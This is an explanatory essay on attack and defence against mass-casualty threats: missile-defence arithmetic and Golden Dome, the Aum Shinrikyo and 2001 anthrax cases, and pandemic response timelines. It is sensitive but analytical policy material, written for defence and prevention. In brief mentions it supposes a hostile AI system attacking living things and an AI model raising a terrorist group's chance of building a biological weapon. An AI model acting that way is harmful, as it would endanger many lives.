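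Suppose every surviving missile hits ($Q = 1$) and each interceptor works 80% of the time ($P = 0.8$). With two interceptors per missile, a missile gets through only if both miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

| Missiles | Interceptors | Chance that each missile gets through | Average hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 4% | 4 |
| 200 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 200 | 400 | 4% | 8 |
| 400 | 800 | 4% | 16 |

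If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender adds no interceptors, the hits rise tenfold. If the defender doubles its interceptors too, the hits still double. To bring the hits from 200 missiles back down to 4, the defender would need 525 interceptors, with three for each of 125 missiles and two for each of the other 75.

A defence that stops most missiles can be very useful when they carry conventional explosives. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, after giving advance warning, and about half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. About ten hit their targets, which included two air bases, and did little damage.

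But one nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large American city. If each missile has a 4% chance of getting through, the defence has a 66% chance of stopping all ten missiles in an attack of ten, and less than a 2% chance of stopping all of them in an attack of a hundred.

### Decoys and shared failures

The formula multiplies together each interceptor's chance of missing, which is correct only if the interceptors fail independently. GMD destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of success, a missile would have a 4% chance of getting past four of them. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead.

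The tests do not justify that confidence. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys they used were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and they programmed the interceptor to use that difference. They had not yet tried GMD against several missiles at once.

A design flaw could also make every interceptor miss for the same reason. Suppose this happens in one attack out of ten, while each interceptor still works 80% of the time overall. With two interceptors per missile, an average of 11 missiles out of 100 get through, compared with 4 if failures were independent. Only about one missile gets through in nine attacks out of ten, but all 100 get through in the tenth. Adding interceptors hardly helps, since using five per missile would cut the average to 0.03 if failures were independent, but the shared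 flaw keeps it at 10.

Decoys cause a similar problem. Because space has no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of 100 missiles released one decoy that defenders could not tell from the warhead, 200 interceptors would face 200 objects, and 20 warheads would get through. With nine decoys per missile, the defenders could shoot at only a fifth of the objects, and 84 warheads would get through. GMD's 44 interceptors, fired four at a time, are enough for 11 objects, so a single missile with ten convincing decoys could use them all up.

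Defenders could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. The United States has never tested GMD this way, and according to the study, the system's sensors probably could not reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. North Korea's decoys may be less effective than these examples assume, since the details of its programme are not public. But the US intelligence community judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably develop simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested ICBMs.

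Adding interceptors would eventually protect the target only if defenders could reach saturation, the point at which every possible path to the target leads into an interceptor. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that even a virtually unlimited supply would achieve this, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another. They conclude that growth in missile forces on both sides probably always favours the attacker.

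### Golden Dome

The United States is nevertheless planning a much larger defence, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the country from every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. In May 2025 he said that the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

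The schedule has since lengthened, and the Pentagon now wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the full system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The immediate aim is also narrower than the order. In September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said it was prioritising defence against attacks by "rogue" nations and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes this as the first public detail on how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out the order.

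Most testing so far has been of components. The first large-scale tests focused on command systems and software (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Motor problems caused an 18-month delay to the ground-based Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to supplement GMD's existing interceptors (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026).

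The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for the US Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost of the planned design at $185 billion and says outside analysts misunderstand it. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different systems, since the Pentagon had not published its design and had refused the CBO's requests for briefings.

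Most of the $1.2 trillion would pay for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the budget office's explanation that the interceptors must orbit low enough to reach a missile during its boost phase, and that satellites in low orbits cannot stay above one place. To have 20 within reach at any moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the country would need 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each usable shot. Each would last about five years, so maintaining that number for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

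The American Physical Society estimated that stopping a small attack of ten missiles would take at least 4,000 interceptors for the Hwasong-15 and about 16,000 for the Hwasong-18. The budget office expects that Russia or China could overwhelm its version of the system with existing forces.

Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but later funding is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for 2027, most of it through a special budget procedure. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion and called for an independent cost estimate.

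A large defence could also cause rivals to build more missiles. Russia has announced several weapons designed to get past US defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. In the salvo example, 100 extra missiles raised the hits from 4 to 40, so adding missiles may cost the attacker much less than the defence they overcome.

### Drones launched from close by

Saturation is more plausible against a swarm of drones if the defender also uses drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defensive drones could coordinate, hover around a target and attack several intruders in turn, whereas an interceptor missile gets only one attempt. In the example with 200 missiles and 200 interceptors, 40 missiles got through. If the interceptors were drones that each had time for three attempts, with an 80% chance of success at each, an average of 1.6 attackers would get through. Garfinkel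 and Dafoe still consider eventual saturation far from certain, and the argument matters less if the defender relies mainly on guns.

Swarm attacks were called speculative in 2019. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that trucks had carried close to the targets. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Many of the aircraft hit were long-range bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces.

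One of the bases is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. That distance would normally have given Russia hours to notice an attack by slow aircraft, but the trucks reduced the warning to minutes. Ukraine said the operation took a year and a half to prepare, so Russia had a long time to discover it before the drones took off. A state's intelligence service carried out the attack, and a single actor would find such an operation much harder to arrange.

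### Scarce material and inspection

Controlling access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium has protected cities from nuclear terrorism better than any defence around the cities. Making either material takes large plants, skilled staff and usually years of work. Some states can manage this, but a single actor would almost certainly have to steal or buy the material.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants. The agency bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on how long it would take to turn the material into part of a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material could go straight into a weapon, and within about a year if it would need further enrichment.

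Detection helps only if other governments then stop the project. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had nearly four years of warning but did not prevent the test.

Most of the world's weapon-usable material is in the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, which international inspectors have no general right to check. Each state relies on its own guards and alarms. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. They set off alarms, but the guards were used to false alarms and responded slowly. The activists wanted to protest and had no means of getting inside.

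This protection has to be nearly perfect. The world has more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. In its inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. That is about 1/40,000 of 1,000 tonnes.

Political scientists disagree about how likely terrorists are to overcome these barriers. Graham Allison predicted in 2004 that, unless policy changed, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was more likely than not within ten years. John Mueller responded with a list of about twenty tasks that a group would have to complete. If the group had an even chance of completing each task, its chance of completing them all would be less than one in a million.

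Mueller's figure understates the risk if the tasks are linked. A group with skilled members or help from inside a nuclear plant would do better at many of them, and more than one group might try. The ten years in Allison's forecast passed without an attack, which counts against it, though governments removed highly enriched uranium from many countries during that time. Mueller seems closer to right as long as material stays scarce, but a group that obtained a finished weapon could skip most of the tasks.

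### Locks on weapons

Locks on the weapons protect against that kind of theft. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear explosion unless someone enters the right code. Some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The military also requires at least two authorised people to be present for sensitive work, so that a rogue officer cannot act alone.

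If a nuclear weapon is stolen, a code lock gives the authorities time to find it before the thieves can use it. The lock does not make the nuclear material harmless, and it does not stop someone who has the code. Nuclear-armed states differ in how far they rely on these locks. Britain's submarine crews, for example, can launch their missiles without a code from London.

### Retaliation and groups with nothing to threaten

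Material controls and locks cannot stop a government from using weapons it already owns. The main restraint on governments has been fear of retaliation by forces that would survive a first strike, especially submarines hidden at sea.

Missile submarines reverse the problem of coverage, because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation must destroy every submarine, while the victim needs only one to survive. If a country had five submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each, there would be a 41% chance that at least one survived. A single US missile submarine can carry dozens of nuclear warheads, and its crew can wait hours or days before firing.

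The threat of retaliation is much less effective against a terrorist group, which has no territory to lose. Missile defence would not help either if the group brought a bomb in by truck or ship. A government can still threaten any state that supplies the bomb, because laboratories may be able to trace nuclear material to its source. That threat gives states a reason to guard their stocks well and not to supply terrorists. It does not deter thieves, and tracing the material might take weeks.

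Most of the chances to stop such a group therefore come before it builds the bomb or while it is moving it. If guards notice a theft at once, they may have weeks or months to recover the material, but there may be almost no time left if nobody notices until the bomb reaches a city.

### One leader with authority to launch

A leader with sole authority to order a nuclear attack already has the weapons and can have them unlocked. The US president needs nobody's consent. The two-person rule applies to the crews who carry out the order, not to the president's decision. Such a leader is not quite a single actor, because officers must carry out the order and could refuse if they thought it illegal. But they are trained to respond within minutes, and few would have enough information to judge an order that looked valid.

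The threat of retaliation deters a leader who wants to survive and cares about the country. It may fail against one who is suicidal, delusional or mistaken about an incoming attack. A US president warned of a large Russian strike might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the strike destroyed them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

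Requiring a second official to approve a launch would guard against one person's madness or error, but it would slow the decision. The delay matters much less when no missiles are incoming, so a government could require a second approval only for using nuclear weapons first. It could also give up the option of launching on warning and rely on its submarines to retaliate later.

Sole authority also makes a surprise strike on the leader more attractive, since the strike might prevent any order to retaliate. President Eisenhower dealt with this danger by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. That made retaliation more certain but increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

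## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for nuclear weapons. It never came close to building one, but it killed more than 20 people with chemical weapons in 1994 and 1995. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Both attackers had advantages that most would-be mass murderers lack. Aum was very rich, and the FBI concluded that the sender of the letters was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory.

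### Aum's money and its failed biological programme

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and soon began to predict an apocalypse. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara's followers were at first going to avert the disaster, later they would be its only survivors, and in the end he wanted them to bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won no seats. Its leaders had already turned to murder. In 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

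By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), it had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, more than $1 billion in assets and a policy of recruiting scientists. Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

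*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the cult's weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with former leaders, including some on death row. Between 1990 and 1993 members repeatedly sprayed what they hoped were biological weapons at sites including Japan's parliament and Tokyo's main international airport. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either of the two agents it tried to produce.

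Aum's attempt would probably have failed anyway for several other reasons. Bleek expects that Aum would have struggled to grow a harmful strain, its members would almost certainly have infected or poisoned themselves, and their crude spraying would have reached few other people. The head of the programme had done doctoral research on viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as explaining that biology requires "a hands-on feel", which matters less in chemistry. Guards, filters and medicines played no part in the failure, and the authorities did not know that Aum had tried.

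### What the police knew

Japanese police came close to discovering the weapons programmes at least twice. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on it. Aum's leadership took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the cult's chemical and biological facilities. Serious biological work did not resume until 1992, so the fraud investigation inadvertently delayed it by more than a year. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo. Police took samples but tested them only after the subway attack two years later.

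On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential area of Matsumoto. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the toll as 8 dead and 140 injured, based on trial records. Police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims. Attention later shifted to Aum, and newspapers connected the cult with sarin and with Matsumoto before the Tokyo attack, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

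Those reports alarmed Asahara. Japan's Ministry of Justice writes in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that he ordered the subway attack to prevent a police raid he believed was imminent. Police still raided the cult's main compound two days later.

The authorities had almost nine months between the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, which would have been plenty of time if they had identified the culprits sooner. Much of the delay came in deciding to act, because police needed evidence against a religious organisation with strong legal protection, and a premature raid might have found nothing. But once the suspicion became public, Aum could act on it too, and it attacked Tokyo before police raided the group.

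### The Tokyo subway attack

On 20 March 1995, during the morning rush hour, five Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin in five train cars on three lines that pass through Tokyo's government district. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports a 14th death, in March 2020, of a victim who had been ill for 25 years. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 54 people with severe injuries and 980 with moderate ones, so most of those who sought help had milder symptoms or none.

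Sarin can kill within minutes, and the subway could not detect it before passengers began to collapse. The gas reached 15 stations, and two subway workers died after removing it from a train. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes a woman who tried to resuscitate a victim at the scene and then arrived at hospital in cardiac arrest. Hospitals are also a local safeguard, and the attack partly disabled them because patients carried sarin in on their bodies and clothes. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems to nuclear weapon attack* reports that 23% of healthcare workers became ill.

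The attackers' haste probably saved more lives than anything the defenders did. The University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* notes that Aum made the sarin hurriedly, and Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan* adds that pure sarin would have killed significantly more people. Doctors must have saved some of the worst poisoned, though nobody knows how many. It also helped that sarin cannot multiply. Contaminated victims harmed some of the people who treated them, but the poison weakened as it passed from person to person, whereas a contagious disease can start again at full strength in each new patient.

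### How the anthrax letters came to light

The anthrax attack unfolded over weeks. The main dates come from the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) and from Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*:

| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Postmark on the letters to two New York news organisations |
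| 22 September | First victim develops symptoms |
| 3–4 October | Doctors in Florida identify the first case |
| 9 October | Postmark on the letters to two senators |
| 15 October | Senate staff open one of those letters |
| 16 October | Four postal workers in the Washington area fall ill |
| 21 October | First postal worker dies, and the Washington sorting centre closes |

Twenty-two people developed anthrax. Eleven had the skin form, and all of them survived. The other 11 had inhaled the spores, and five of them died.

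Nine people had fallen ill before anyone recognised the 2001 anthrax attack. The first victim had symptoms for 27 days before a laboratory test gave the right diagnosis, because few American doctors had ever seen anthrax. Doctors discovered the attack 15 days after the first postmark, when a patient in Florida was sick enough for them to test his spinal fluid. The sender posted the second set of letters almost a week later.

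The response in the Senate was much faster. The letter stated that it contained anthrax, so staff knew of the danger as soon as they opened it. Hsu, Lukacs and colleagues (2002), in *The Public Health Response and Epidemiologic Investigation*, report that everyone in the immediate area promptly received antibiotics. Nasal swabs from 28 of the 625 people tested were positive, yet none of the staff became ill. Investigators could date the exposure of six postal workers, whose symptoms appeared four to six days later. Doctors who acted within hours therefore had days to spare, so the timing condition held.

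The response failed to protect some of the postal workers who had handled the letter before it reached the Senate. Spores had escaped from the sealed envelope as it passed through sorting machines. Officials had not thought this likely, and their guidance recommended antibiotics only for people directly exposed to an opened letter. The Washington sorting centre stayed open for six days after Senate staff opened the letter, and two of its workers died. Even an immediate warning to postal workers on 15 October would have come only a day before four of them fell ill, so it might not have saved everyone.

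About 32,000 people started antibiotics, and Jernigan and colleagues found no further cases at the suspected sites among those who did. The antibiotics may have prevented fewer cases than this suggests. Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues (2002) found in *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* that only 44% of people kept to the 60-day course, and 21% at one New York postal facility. Because no cases followed despite this, many of these people had probably inhaled few spores or none.

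Two other things kept the toll low. Inhalational anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the outbreak could grow only through contaminated mail. The last victim, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, probably caught the disease from a letter contaminated by other mail, but there were very few such cases even though the affected facilities handled 85 million items after 9 October. The attacker also chose to send only a few envelopes, perhaps five or six, whereas Aum's attacks were limited by its failures. Jernigan and colleagues expect that more envelopes would have caused many more infections.

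### Seven years to name a suspect

Investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and considered over 1,000 people. In 2002 the public learned that they were interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory. They later cleared him. By 2007 genetic tests had led them to a flask of spores at the same laboratory, in the care of Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek charges. In 2010 the US Department of Justice closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

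No court tested that conclusion, and the scientific evidence for it is weaker than the department claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove that it was. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, a possibility the investigators had not rigorously explored. The reviewers could not tell how much skill the sender needed. They did not examine the other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory, and took no view on whether he was guilty.

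If the FBI was right, upstream control failed because the attacker was a trusted insider. Locks and guards kept outsiders away from the spores, but Ivins needed access to do his job. The threat of punishment did not stop the sender either, whoever it was, and it would be hard to make that threat convincing when identifying a culprit takes seven years. Prosecutors argued that Ivins feared for his vaccine work, which a national scare would make more valuable. Creating a scare did not require killing thousands, so the low death toll is poor evidence that a trained insider could not have done worse.

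### The case for doubting bioterrorism

Sceptics can point to a long record with very few deaths. A 2015 review cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Many such incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Other counts differ because they define an incident differently. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* finds 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020. For chemical attacks, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 incidents and 44 deaths. It attributes only seven of those deaths to the Tokyo attack, half the current official figure, but correcting this error would raise the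 total only to about 50.

Aum strengthens the sceptics' case because it had more money, time and staff than almost any terrorist group is likely to have, and it still could not make a working biological weapon. The one attacker who did kill people with a biological weapon was, according to the FBI, a specialist in one of the world's leading laboratories. Simpler weapons have been far deadlier. A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, twelve times as many as the sarin had. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts.

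According to the University of Maryland review, several politicians and scholars predicted after 2001 that a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would occur within five or ten years. No such attack occurred. Fear of such an attack also has drawbacks. After the letters, the United States greatly expanded its research on dangerous pathogens, which gave more people the kind of access that Ivins had.

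This is a strong argument against claims that bioterrorism is easy or that a catastrophe is overdue, but it is less informative about rare disasters. If each of the 42 incidents had carried a 2% chance of killing thousands, there would still have been a 43% chance that none did. At one incident a year, a 2% chance would mean such an attack about every 50 years. Leaving out the hoaxes makes the sample smaller still. Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state groups or individuals to produce biological weapons and spread them through the air, both described here.

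The average toll also depends heavily on rare attacks that a short record will probably miss. If terrorists killed a million people in one attack every thousand years on average, that would be 1,000 deaths a year, but a 43-year record would have a 96% chance of containing no such attack.

The details of Aum's failure are more informative than the count, and only partly reassuring. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be more competent. Aum kept trying biological weapons for years despite its failures, and killed people once it switched to chemical ones. Bleek therefore treats failed attacks as possible warnings of more successful ones.

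### Does the balance ever change for long?

In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok offered a broader reason for calm. He argued that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much, even when technology has. The cost of computing fell by seven orders of magnitude after the 1970s without giving hackers or their victims a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude, but biological attacks did not become noticeably more common or more harmful. From 1400 to 2013, the share of the world's population dying in war rose and fell with almost no long-run trend.

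Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers must secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier also leaves each side more exposed to them. A related argument is that defenders adapt, and spend more to protect more valuable targets. Accurate long-range rifles might have caused a wave of presidential assassinations, but bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

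O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, finds this less reassuring. O'Keefe argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance, because strong defences can prolong a war and raise its toll, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage can also be enough, since a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has to go on the defensive. And the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600, even though the average shows no trend. One reader weakens that last point by commenting that older wars could be just as destructive for the countries that fought them, but affected a smaller part of the world at any one time.

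O'Keefe's remaining objection applies most directly to small actors. He was writing about a hostile AI system that might not need to protect itself from a weapon that harms only living things. Some human attackers are in a similar position. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, a recent essay on catastrophic risks, gives the lone bioterrorist as a case in which one side is always the defender. Aum had much more to protect than a person who posts letters anonymously, so it fits Tabarrok's explanation better. Fear of losing its buildings, money and thousands of members led it to dismantle its laboratories in 1990, and later to attack the subway.

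Defenders can adapt to a new kind of attack only if they have time and enough of them survive. American postal and health officials learned from the first infections that sealed letters could be dangerous, and they could apply the lesson within weeks because the attack was small. After a big enough attack, there might be nobody left to adapt. The need for survivors also biases the historical record, because people can only look back on a history that their civilisation survived. This bias limits what we can infer from the record about attacks that could destroy civilisation, but not about an attack that killed a million people, which would have left billions of witnesses. The absence of any attack on that scale is therefore evidence that such attacks have been difficult.

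Whether they stay difficult depends on how scarce the necessary skill remains. Bleek's account suggests four obstacles for a group like Aum: obtaining a harmful agent, growing it, avoiding accidents and spreading it. If the group had an independent one-in-ten chance of overcoming each, it would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If training, better equipment or help from an AI model raised each chance to one in two, it would succeed once in 16. Protection from a series of obstacles therefore shrinks quickly if they all become easier together, and Aum's failures would then be a poor guide to what the next group could do.

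## A contagious pathogen released without warning

A contagious disease can spread from each victim to others, unlike the sarin in the Tokyo subway and the anthrax in the American mail. The COVID-19 pandemic began with at most a handful of infected people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it had caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

### Growth against response time

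If the number of cases doubles every $T$ days, one case grows after $t$ days to

$$N(t) = 2^{t/T}$$

In March 2020, before restrictions took effect, cases in several European countries doubled about every three days. At that pace, one case becomes 1,048,576 after 60 days of undetected spread, or 20 doublings. Each further ten days multiplies the number by ten.

With this arithmetic, an attacker's resources no longer limit the damage. An attacker who infects ten people at the start instead of one gains only ten days, so a tenfold increase in effort does as much harm as a ten-day delay in the response. In the model of a thousand towns, an attacker with one unit of force could threaten only one town at a time, but here the victims spread the infection to the other towns.

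For the same reason, protecting one city achieves little. Suppose a city stops 99% of infected travellers at its borders. If the number of infected travellers grows tenfold every ten days, the city receives as many on day 60 as it would otherwise have received on day 40. The controls delay the epidemic by 20 days and do nothing for anyone outside. A place can do better if it also stops the cases that get through from spreading. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and eliminated local spread. It recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, by which time most of its people had been vaccinated, but few places are islands that can close for so long.

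Deaths are a late signal of an outbreak. If a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, the first death will typically come about three weeks after the 100th person is infected. If cases double every three days, they will have doubled seven more times by then, to about 12,800.

The formula is only good for the early part of an epidemic. At a three-day doubling time it would infect everyone on Earth by day 99, which cannot happen, because infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune. Growth also differs between places and seasons, and people become more careful. At the other end, a chain that starts with one person can die out by luck. If each case infects two others on average, with only chance variation around that figure, about a fifth of such chains disappear. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time:

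| Doubling time | Cases after 60 days |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.1 billion |
| 3 days | 1 million |
| 4 days | 33,000 |
| 6 days | 1,000 |

Defenders can fail to prevent many infections and still stop an epidemic, an advantage they lack against nuclear weapons. An epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect $R$ people, defenders must prevent a share $1 - 1/R$ of infections, or half when $R$ is 2 and two thirds when it is 3. For measles, with an $R$ of about 15, the share is 93%. Several partly effective measures can together reach the required share. Three that each prevent 40% of infections, independently of one another, would cut an $R$ of 4 to 0.86. In practice the measures are not independent, since people who ignore one precaution often ignore the others.

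### How long the response to COVID-19 took

| Date | Event | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-December 2019 | First known patients fall ill in Wuhan | About −30 |
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases | −11 |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | 19 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a trial vaccine | 65 |
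| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first with results from a large trial | 326 |
| About November 2021 | Half the world's population has had at least one dose | About 660 |

Genetic evidence suggests that SARS-CoV-2 had been spreading for some weeks before the first known cases. Doctors still noticed it fairly quickly, given that its symptoms look like those of other infections. Many governments then took much longer to act, so a better warning system alone would not have helped them. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, but most European countries and American states waited until March, more than two months after the first report.

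Designing the vaccine was the quickest part. The American company Moderna settled on a design two days after the sequence appeared. Testing and building up production took most of the 326 days before the British authorisation, and getting a first dose to half the world took another eleven months. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines, though late, still prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

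### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to shorten the middle stage. It aims to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments and an authorised vaccine, ready for production at scale, within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat.

For COVID-19, 100 days from WHO's declaration would have been 9 May 2020. The world had by then confirmed fewer than 300,000 deaths, so most of the 15 million deaths were still to come, and a vaccine at that point could have saved millions of people. But the mission's 100 days only cover the time until a vaccine is ready for mass production. At the peak of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, in mid-2021, health workers gave about 40 million doses a day. Even if they had worked at that rate from the first day, giving half the world a first dose would have taken another 100 days.

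A faster epidemic could be over by then, as Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a plan for defence against deliberate pandemics. In the 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, it infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. Esvelt expects that a virus released in several places at once would spread faster still. The comparison with Omicron somewhat understates what defenders could do, since many countries had relaxed their restrictions by then and most people who caught it were at little risk of dying. People would have tried harder to stop a deadlier virus.

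Whether a vaccine within 100 days is fast enough depends on how much other measures slow the disease in the meantime. If cases double every three days, 100 days is long enough for the disease to infect everyone. If other measures stretch the doubling time to 30 days, cases grow only tenfold before the vaccine is ready.

The 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases in the 2024 financial year. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later trial phase in the year since the previous assessment. Funding rose by 21% for platform technologies, which developers can adapt quickly to a new disease and which matter most for an unknown pathogen. Much of that funding came from the US government,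 which in August 2025 ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

### Deterring and delaying attackers

In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own. His forecast depends on someone publicly identifying a virus that would cause a new pandemic. Nobody had credibly done so at the time, but researchers were looking for such viruses in animals and planned to publish what they found.

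Esvelt sorts possible attackers by how hard they are to deter. Powerful nations have little use for a weapon that would spread back to their own people. Rogue states might want one as a threat, but they also have a lot to lose. Extremists who want to coerce a government are harder to deter. "Zealots", who want mass death for its own sake, can be deterred only if they believe an attack would fail. Esvelt puts their number at more than 1,000, which is a guess, like Bostrom's figure of one in a million. He suggests better methods for tracing an attack to its source, which took seven years in the case of the anthrax letters. He also warns against automatic retaliation, because someone could stage an attack to frame another country.

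The remaining option against zealots is to delay them. Esvelt proposes that governments stop funding research to identify pandemic viruses and agree a treaty banning the most informative experiments, modelled on the nuclear test ban. He would also require laboratories to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

These measures are a form of upstream control. Esvelt thinks they would cost governments nothing and barely slow useful science. Researchers who search for dangerous viruses would dispute that, since they hope to give vaccine developers a head start. Esvelt replies that most animal viruses will never infect people on a large scale, and that identifying the dangerous ones would be expected to kill a hundred times as many people as it saved. That ratio depends on how likely misuse is, which nobody knows. The case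 for delay is still fairly strong, because a government can restart a research programme it stopped needlessly but cannot withdraw a published genetic sequence that thousands of people have copied.

### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

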